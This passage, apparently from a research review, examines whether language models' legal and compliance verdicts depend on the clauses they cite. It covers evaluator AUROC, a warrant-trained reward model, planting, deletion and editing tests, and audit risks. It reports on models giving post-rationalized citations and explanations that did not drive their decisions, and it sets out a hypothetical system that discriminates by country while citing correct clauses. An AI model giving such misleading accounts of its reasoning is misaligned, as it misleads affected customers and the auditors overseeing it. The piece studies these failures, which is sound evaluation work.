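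The reviewers also judged responses against the supplied references, so their check couldn't correct errors in them. That matters because Xiao and Cai found faults in three of the four source datasets.

### Related measurements

Liao (2026), in *Knowing the Form, Not the Function*, found a similar mismatch when models had to rely on memory. He gave four models 238 multiple-choice questions from Taiwan's bar examination without the statutes. The prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning but not citations, and the models usually cited statutes anyway. Among correct answers on criminal law, 34.9% to 66.3%, depending on the model, did not cite the provision that governs the question.

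Only some of these misses are responses that cited no provision. Across civil and criminal law, 18% to 41% of all responses chose the right option but cited only provisions other than the reference one. Liao acknowledges that some of those provisions may also have been relevant, because each question has a single reference provision. The multiple-choice format probably also widens the gap between correct answers and correct citations, since a model can eliminate wrong options without knowing the governing rule. None of the four models was among the most capable of the time.

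*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that small models also often reason badly on general question sets, with flawed reasoning in 50% to 69% of the correct answers from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The study uses a general score for reasoning quality, so its percentages aren't comparable with the warrant gap.

Evidence from closed frontier models is more reassuring. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 with a correct answer, 24 contained an error. Most errors were in side remarks, in attempts that the model later corrected or in steps that didn't affect the answer. Only two failed in the argument that supported the answer.

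That is barely 1% of the correct solutions, but Yeadon and colleagues counted false statements, not omissions, and a response that overlooks a waiver may say nothing false. Their result makes it less likely that frontier models often reach correct decisions through broken arguments, but it doesn't show how often those models leave out an exception.

### Whether other models can find the gaps

A company can't run Zhao and colleagues' program on its live cases, because a new case has no reference warrant. It can instead have another model read each response and estimate whether the warrant is complete. Zhao and colleagues tested 17 such evaluators. Fourteen were language models with written instructions, and three were existing scoring models, which output only a number.

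They compared the evaluators by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that an evaluator scores a randomly chosen complete warrant higher than a randomly chosen incomplete one, counting a tie as half. Suppose two complete warrants score 0.9 and 0.6, and two incomplete ones score 0.7 and 0.6. Of the four pairs, the complete warrant scores higher in two, lower in one and the same in one, so AUROC is 2.5 ÷ 4 = 62.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

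Across all responses, GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest of the 17 evaluators, at 70.19%. On correct answers alone, it scored 53.44%, and the highest score was 57.69%, from the small model Qwen3.5-4B. The drop shows that the evaluators were mostly detecting wrong answers. That works on the mixed set because a wrong answer always has an incomplete warrant, but when every answer is correct, an evaluator has to notice what is missing from the reasoning.

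GPT-5.6 Sol also extracted the claims for the labels. For that task, it only had to list what a response stated, and a program used the reference warrant to find omissions. Without the reference, the model had to determine what a complete warrant would contain.

In use, many of the evaluators would approve nearly everything. At the threshold the researchers set for it, Llama-3.1-70B accepted 98% of complete warrants and caught only 11% of incomplete ones. Yeadon and colleagues found a similar weakness in their physics study. When eight models judged solutions with correct answers without seeing the reference answer, their average balanced accuracy was 0.586. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of sound ones passed, so chance is 0.5.

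#### Why the evaluators may be better than they look

The instructions for the fourteen language models allowed harmless omissions, but the labels made no exception for them. A judge that followed its instructions and approved the valid argument in the contract case would therefore have had a lower AUROC.

Errors in the labels also limit the score. In the rough correction, the program labels 40.2 of every 100 correct answers incomplete, but about 15.2 of those, or 38%, are really complete. Suppose a judge gave a high score to every warrant that the human reviewers would accept and a low score to every other. It would give high scores to 92.7% of the responses labelled complete and low scores to only 62% of those labelled incomplete. Its AUROC would be

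*(92.7 + 62) ÷ 2 ≈ 77%*

So 57.69% is still poor, but a realistic ceiling is closer to 77% than to 100%.

The comparison among correct answers rests on 2,720 responses to 90 cases, and the researchers planned it only after seeing the results for all responses. With so few cases, the evaluators' ranking is uncertain. For instance, Qwen3.5-4B ranked above the 27-billion-parameter model in the same family, which reached 52.64%, but it seems unlikely that the smaller model is better at this task.

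### A scorer trained on warrant labels

Zhao and colleagues then trained three evaluators of their own. Each was a reward model, which gives a response a single score. Developers often use reward models to rank responses or train other models. All started from Qwen3.5-9B and trained on the same responses, but they differed in the information they received and the label they learned to predict. The table gives their results among correct answers, averaged over three training runs.

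| Scorer | Input besides the prompt | Label learned | AUROC | Incomplete warrants caught | Complete warrants accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-only | Decision | Correct or not | 51.86% | 17.55% | 86.13% |
| Full-response | Decision and reasoning | Correct or not | 58.87% | 20.69% | 87.02% |
| Warrant-RM | Decision and reasoning | Complete or not | 69.24% | 33.56% | 84.16% |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because they differ only in the label. Training on warrant labels raised AUROC by about ten percentage points. Gains across the four tracks ranged from 5 points for transactions to 17 for contracts.

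Warrant-RM's lead over the 17 existing evaluators is harder to interpret. It had learned Zhao and colleagues' definition of completeness from thousands of labeled examples, along with any consistent errors in the labels. The language models were given only a paragraph of instructions with a somewhat different definition. The researchers kept related cases from appearing in both the training and test data, so Warrant-RM couldn't have memorized the test cases. But the test used the same four tracks and six models as the training data, so we don't know how well Warrant-RM would do on marketing emails or on responses from a newer model.

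Even on familiar material, it would be a weak filter. For 1,000 correct decisions with a gap of 40.2%, the rates in the table give:

- 402 incomplete warrants, of which it flags about 135 and misses about 267
- 598 complete warrants, of which it wrongly flags about 95

A reviewer who read the 230 flagged responses would find 135 incomplete warrants, compared with about 92 in a random sample of the same size. That makes Warrant-RM useful for deciding which responses to read first, but a compliance department couldn't assume that an unflagged response is properly explained.

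### Choosing among sixteen responses

A scorer can also improve the output directly if the system returns the highest-scoring of several responses. The table shows the results of choosing among all 16 responses from one model to one prompt. A perfect chooser would pick a response with the desired property whenever there was one.

| Method of choosing | Complete warrants | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
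| Random | 51.0% | 72.6% |
| Final-only | 56.3% | 80.8% |
| Full-response | 59.5% | 82.0% |
| Warrant-RM | 60.7% | 82.5% |
| Perfect | 76.4% | 89.6% |

Warrant-RM did best on both measures, but it beat the outcome-trained scorer that saw the same text by only 1.2 and 0.5 percentage points. The lead was small partly because all 16 responses often had the same label, so choosing between them made no difference. Where the labels differed, Warrant-RM led by 2.2 points for complete warrants and 1.7 for correct decisions. Nearly all of the improvement over a random choice comes from scoring the responses at all, and training on warrants adds little.

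Responses selected by Warrant-RM have more complete warrants than randomly chosen ones mainly because more of their decisions are correct. The share of correct decisions that lack complete grounds falls only from 29.7% with random choice to 26.4% with Warrant-RM. Because a complete warrant requires a correct decision, we can calculate this share by dividing the first column by the second and subtracting the result from 100%. These figures pool correct answers across models, so the more accurate models count for more than in the 40.2% average.

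The perfect chooser reaches only 76.4% because in almost a quarter of the groups, weighted as in the table, none of the 16 responses had a complete warrant. No scorer can select a complete warrant from those groups, so the operator would need a better model or a prompt that asks for every condition. Generating 16 responses also takes roughly 16 times as much compute as generating one.

Selecting responses this way favors the fullest written explanation, regardless of what produced the decision. Suppose a model rejects a claim in all 16 responses because it resembles claims seen in training, and one response also discusses the waiver and the missing coverage. Warrant-RM would probably select that response, and Zhao and colleagues' program would label its warrant complete, even though neither the waiver nor the missing coverage affected the decision.

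## Whether the cited clause drove the decision

A tester can find out whether a model used the clause it cites only by changing the input and watching the output, or by looking inside the model. Wallat and colleagues' definition requires a faithful citation to have had a causal effect on the answer, which rules out post-rationalized citations.

A tester can check two consequences of the definition. If the tester alters the relevant part of the cited document, the model should change its answer or reach the same answer another way. If the tester adds irrelevant text and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

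### The planting experiment

Wallat and colleagues tested the second consequence in 2024 on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. They took questions from Natural Questions, a set of real user queries with answers in Wikipedia, and gave the model five passages for each. From each answer they picked a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", appended it to a different passage, and asked the question again. A bare phrase is not evidence for anything, so a model that cites the altered passage for that phrase is probably matching words.

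| Passage that received the phrase | How often the model then cited it |
|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% |
| A relevant passage it had not cited | 57% |
| A passage it had cited for something else | 55% |

These percentages cover only the 63% to 70% of runs in which the new answer repeated the old statement.

The 57% figure comes from one model, one dataset and the highest of three variants. It measures how often the model cited a passage that someone had tampered with, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The model could also cite several passages for one statement, so it may sometimes have cited the tampered passage in addition to the original. Wallat and colleagues nonetheless summarize the result as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) applies it to current citing systems in general.

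### A controlled reproduction

In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment on smaller models and added a control, which is the same run without the planted phrase. They then subtracted:

*attributable rate = P(cites the passage, phrase planted) − P(cites the passage, no phrase)*

The passages that a model already cites for something else show why the control matters. On Natural Questions, one model cited the planted passage somewhere in its answer in 58 of 69 cases, or 84%. Without the phrase it cited the same passages in all 69, because the researchers had picked them for being cited. The phrase had therefore lowered the rate by 16 percentage points. Khan and Bhuyan's main measure avoids this trap by counting a citation only if it belongs to the sentence that supplied the phrase. (Wallat and colleagues also describe looking for citations of the selected statement, so their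 55% need not contain the same error.)

For relevant passages that the model had not cited, the control rate must be zero, because removing the phrase restores the original input and the researchers ran the models so that the same input always gives the same output. For random passages, they had to measure the control rate, and found 17 citations in 7,625 records.

The study compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-following model, with Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three search agents that other teams had trained from it. The teams used reinforcement learning that rewarded an agent when its final answer matched a reference. R-Search was also rewarded for steps in its search, but none of the three was rewarded for citing the right passage. Every model received the same five passages and had to end each sentence with exactly one citation. The planted phrase was always four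 consecutive words from the model's own sentence.

In one case, the base model was asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. When Khan and Bhuyan appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the episode summary, although the Ledger article was still available.

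The table gives the attributable rate, in percent, for relevant passages that the model had not cited.

| Dataset | Text | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

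Khan and Bhuyan conclude that about one citation in seven is unfaithful on Wikipedia-based questions. That matches the base model's results on the first two datasets, but on QAMPARI the rate is one in eleven. They can't tell whether the low rate on RAGTruth comes from its web text or its longer answers.

Training on correct answers did not make citations more faithful. Only one of the twelve comparisons between an agent and the base model was statistically significant, and in that one R-Search was 3.0 points worse on RAGTruth. The study could reliably detect only changes of about seven points or more, so it may have missed a small improvement. The agents also had to work without their own searches, which may have affected them. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model. The study also had no model trained on the same data by other means,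 so it can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of further training in general.

#### What the rate measures

After planting, the passage contains the words of the claim. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing it could count as obeying the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not check a sample by hand.

The test shows what attracts a citation but not where the answer came from. The model may have learned of Heath Ledger's role from the Ledger article both times and attached the wrong citation number the second time. A citation that survives planting may still be a post-rationalization, if the model knew the answer from training and the original passage was still the best match. The one-in-seven rate is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for unfaithful citations in ordinary use, but it is good evidence that four words can be enough to move a citation.

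*How Do LLMs Cite?* (Van Dort and Heuss, 2026) examined what inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct leads it to cite a document. The researchers ran each question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other, and measured how this changed its tendency to start a citation. That tendency depended heavily on whether the same name, such as "Uganda", occurred in both the document and the question. The model's internal state at the answer word mattered less than they had expected.

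When Van Dort and Heuss amplified the components involved in citing, the model supplied more than 90% of the citations it had previously missed, and its answers hardly changed. This suggests that answering and citing are partly separate processes. The researchers did not trace how the model produces its answers, however, so they can't say how far the two processes overlap. They also studied only one small model.

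### Deleting and editing a clause

A reviewer of compliance decisions mostly needs to know whether the verdict depends on the clause. The planting test doesn't measure that, and deleting the clause is a more direct test. For the promotional email whose only fault is the missing unsubscribe link, the tester removes UNSUB from the retrieved clauses and runs the model again. The tester must not rerun the search, because it would replace UNSUB with the clause ranked eleventh.

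A language model can also change its verdict for unrelated reasons, so this test needs a control just as planting does. Deleting an irrelevant clause, such as the one on how long to keep records, provides it:

*effect = P(verdict changes, cited clause deleted) − P(verdict changes, irrelevant clause deleted)*

If the verdict changes in 40 of 100 runs without UNSUB and in 12 of 100 without RECORDS, the effect of UNSUB is 28 percentage points.

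Editing the clause is often more informative. For example, a tester could change CASL's deadline for acting on an unsubscribe request from 10 business days to 5 and tell the model to apply the supplied text.

| Business days the sender took | Under the real clause (10) | Under the edited clause (5) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Complies | Complies |
| 7 | Complies | Violates |
| 12 | Violates | Violates |

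Only the seven-day case tests whether the clause drove the decision, because the verdict should change only in that case. A model that answers from its memory of the Act will output "complies" both times. If the verdict changes with the edit, the clause can control it, though the model may still have relied on memory when the text and its memory agreed.

### What happened when researchers changed the rule

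Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, ran such tests on 3,946 cases from 20 areas of regulation and platform policy. They deleted the governing rule, replaced it with one from another area, or changed "must" and "shall" to "must not" and "shall not". The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed for the four general-purpose models.

| Model | Rule deleted | Rule replaced | Rule negated |
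|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.2 | 11.8 | 13.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 7.9 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.1 | 9.5 | 8.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.6 | 10.3 | 6.5 |

All four models were right on 90% to 92% of cases with the real rule, and deleting it changed their accuracy by less than four points. By comparison, a rule engine that permits whatever no rule forbids would change its verdict on about half of the cases after the deletion, because about half were violations.

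The models may have already known the law, or the case descriptions may have revealed the answers. A third possible explanation is that the standard prompt cut each rule off after 300 characters, roughly 50 words, so the part that decided the case was sometimes missing before anything was deleted. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge this flaw, which makes the small percentages hard to apply to systems that supply whole clauses.

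For each general-purpose model, deleting the rule turned a correct verdict into a wrong one in 94 to 187 cases. In these cases, replacing the rule changed at least 73% of verdicts, which the researchers take as a sign that models follow the rule where it matters. But replacing a rule also removes the original, so the replacement test largely repeats the deletion test.

They also asked the models to quote the most relevant part of the rule before deciding. No model became significantly more accurate, and Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell 2.8 points on the cases chosen for their insensitivity to the rule. These results are weak evidence about whether quoting makes a verdict depend on a clause, because the Llama models were already about 92% accurate on those cases and a verdict can come to depend on a rule without becoming more accurate.

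#### Swapping the legal authority

*Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026), a second study from the same laboratory, compared the authority a model names with the authority its verdict follows. In one task, models read the facts of a human rights case and decided whether there was a violation of Article 8 of the European Convention (private life) or, in a second run, Article 3 (torture and inhuman treatment). Across all the tasks, models named the right authority in 67% to 100% of answers, as the prompt told them to. On the human rights task, six models changed their verdicts between the two runs in only 31% to 59% of cases.

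There was often no reason for the verdict to change, because the same facts can violate both articles or neither. A stricter comparison used confidentiality agreements and included only cases where the correct answers for the two obligations differed. Verdicts changed in 50% to 67% of those cases.

Ordinary mistakes could explain that result. If a model is right with probability *p* on each question, independently, its two verdicts differ when it is right on both or wrong on both:

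*P(verdict changes) = p² + (1 − p)²*

The models' accuracy on this task ranged from 57.7% to 76.7%, which gives 51% to 64%. Models that always considered the obligation but often misjudged it would produce similar figures. With only twelve such cases per model, the experiment can't show that the tested models ignored the obligation.

Another test replaced the name of a cited precedent with "Doe v. Roe" and left the surrounding text unchanged. The models' choice of legal holding changed in at most 22% of cases. The equivalent here would be renaming CASL-UNSUB-001 without changing its wording, and a good system should return the same verdict.

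The study's control may be its most useful result for anyone designing a clause test. Rewording the question alone changed 14% to 23% of verdicts in the human rights task, so a raw count of changed verdicts can greatly overstate a clause's effect.

### When two clauses are each enough

*The Deterministic Horizon* proposes that a compliance verdict citing a paragraph is valid only if removing that paragraph changes the verdict. The email with neither an unsubscribe link nor a named sender is a counterexample. Since UNSUB and IDENT are each enough for "safe-rewrite", removing either one would not change the verdict, so both citations would be invalid even if the system had used both clauses.

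The table shows how three systems would respond to every combination.

| Clauses left in the retrieved set | Acts on either clause | Acts only on UNSUB | Relies on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSUB and IDENT | Safe-rewrite | Safe-rewrite | Safe-rewrite |
| IDENT | Safe-rewrite | Allow | Safe-rewrite |
| UNSUB | Safe-rewrite | Safe-rewrite | Safe-rewrite |
| Neither | Allow | Allow | Safe-rewrite |

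Single deletions can't distinguish the system that acts on either clause from the one that uses neither. Deleting both clauses can.

Automated methods can make the same mistake. Leave-one-out attribution scores clause *i* by how much its removal lowers the probability of the answer:

*score = log p(answer, all clauses) − log p(answer, all clauses except i)*

One rule in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) attributes the output to the model's training whenever no single removal lowers that probability. For this email, the rule could attribute the verdict to training even if the verdict came entirely from the clauses.

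*SelfCite* (2025) describes a better test, which removes all the cited text together and also tries the cited text alone. Adding the two results gives

*score = log p(answer, only the cited text) − log p(answer, everything except the cited text)*

Suppose "safe-rewrite" has a probability of 0.9 when at least one of the two clauses is present and 0.1 when neither is. A trace that cites only UNSUB scores log 0.9 − log 0.9 = 0, even though that clause alone is sufficient for the decision. A trace that cites both clauses scores log 0.9 − log 0.1 ≈ 2.2, and the marketing team learns about both faults from it.

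*Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) also treats redundancy as a failure of leave-one-out. It tests an alternative, the Shapley value, which averages a clause's effect over every order in which a tester could add the clauses. For the system that acts on either clause, UNSUB changes the verdict only when it is added before IDENT, and the reverse is true for IDENT, so each gets ½. Calculating the exact values for ten retrieved clauses would require testing 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so in practice a tester would run only a sample.

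#### How often redundancy hides dependence

In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in long reports, where a figure in a chart often reappears in the text. They took questions that four models had answered correctly and covered up the evidence. Between 76% and 94% of the answers stayed correct when only the officially marked location was covered, but only 20% to 53% did when every copy they had found was covered. For 41% to 56% of the answers, covering only the marked location would therefore have hidden a real dependence on the fact. Each model had only 25 to 32 questions, all chosen because the document repeated the fact, so these percentages don't apply to documents in general.

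As Yuan and colleagues point out, even covering every copy doesn't reveal which one the model read. The same is true of clauses. A system that stops at the first violation it finds and one that checks both clauses would both match the "acts on either clause" column.

Knowledge from training can also be enough to produce the same verdict, as a second sufficient clause can. A model may use the supplied unsubscribe clause, then rely on its memory of anti-spam law once the clause is deleted. A verdict that survives deletion therefore doesn't prove that the model ignored the clause, which is another reason for caution about the 5% to 8% in *Verdict Without the Rule*. A tester can't delete what the model remembers, but can edit a threshold in the supplied text so that the two disagree, or invent a clause that no law contains.

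### Derivations and written traces

A rule engine can answer the question that deletion leaves open. Suppose its Prolog rules include these two:

`unlawful(M) :- violated(unsub_001, M).`

`unlawful(M) :- violated(ident_001, M).`

Prolog tries rules in the order in which they appear. For the email with two faults, it proves the first rule and, unless the program asks for another proof, never tries the second. If the engine logs each step, its trace correctly identifies UNSUB as the clause that produced the verdict. The deletion test is misleading here because deleting UNSUB would not change the verdict.

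A language model generates its trace by the same process as its verdict, and the clauses it lists need not match the computation behind the decision. If the trace comes first, it can influence the verdict, but the model may already have determined the answer before writing it.

The engine's advantage depends on its log, so it disappears if another component edits the log afterwards, as Atf and Lewis's proposed repair for the missing IDENT would. The log also covers only the steps the engine took. If a language model reads the footer and reports "no unsubscribe link", the log shows what the engine derived from that report but not why the model made it.

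### Whether a sound justification is enough

For audit and appeal, it arguably doesn't matter whether the cited clause drove the decision. A customer who appeals a refusal wants to know whether the rules support it. If the explanation names clauses that apply, states the facts correctly and leads to the verdict, the customer can check each step, and the refusal is right whatever happened inside the model. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu and colleagues likewise distinguish whether the reasoning entails the answer from whether the answer depends on the clause it names.

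The reply is persuasive when a competent reviewer checks every explanation and the rules allow only one outcome. The reviewer's check then supports the verdict, and the model has in effect only drafted an argument. But this doesn't satisfy a law that requires the actual reason for a decision, such as the American rules on refusing credit.

It is much weaker when an auditor reads 50 explanations and approves a system that will decide 50,000 more cases. If the verdicts came from the model's memory rather than the retrieved clauses, they may go wrong as soon as the operator updates a clause, even though all 50 explanations were sound.

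Citing a clause that didn't drive the decision also misleads people who act on the explanation. Suppose a model rejects an email because its subject line resembles spam, but cites the missing unsubscribe link. The citation is correct, so the marketing team adds a link and resubmits the email. The model rejects it again because the subject line hasn't changed, perhaps citing a clause that fits less well.

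The problem is most serious when the rules leave room for discretion, because they may then support more than one verdict. The policy on faked web traffic that Xiao and Cai examined lets an investigator either suspend a medium-risk account or issue a warning. A system could suspend accounts from one country and warn those from another, citing the right clause every time. Someone reading a single explanation would find no fault in it. An auditor could find the pattern by rerunning the cases with only the country changed.
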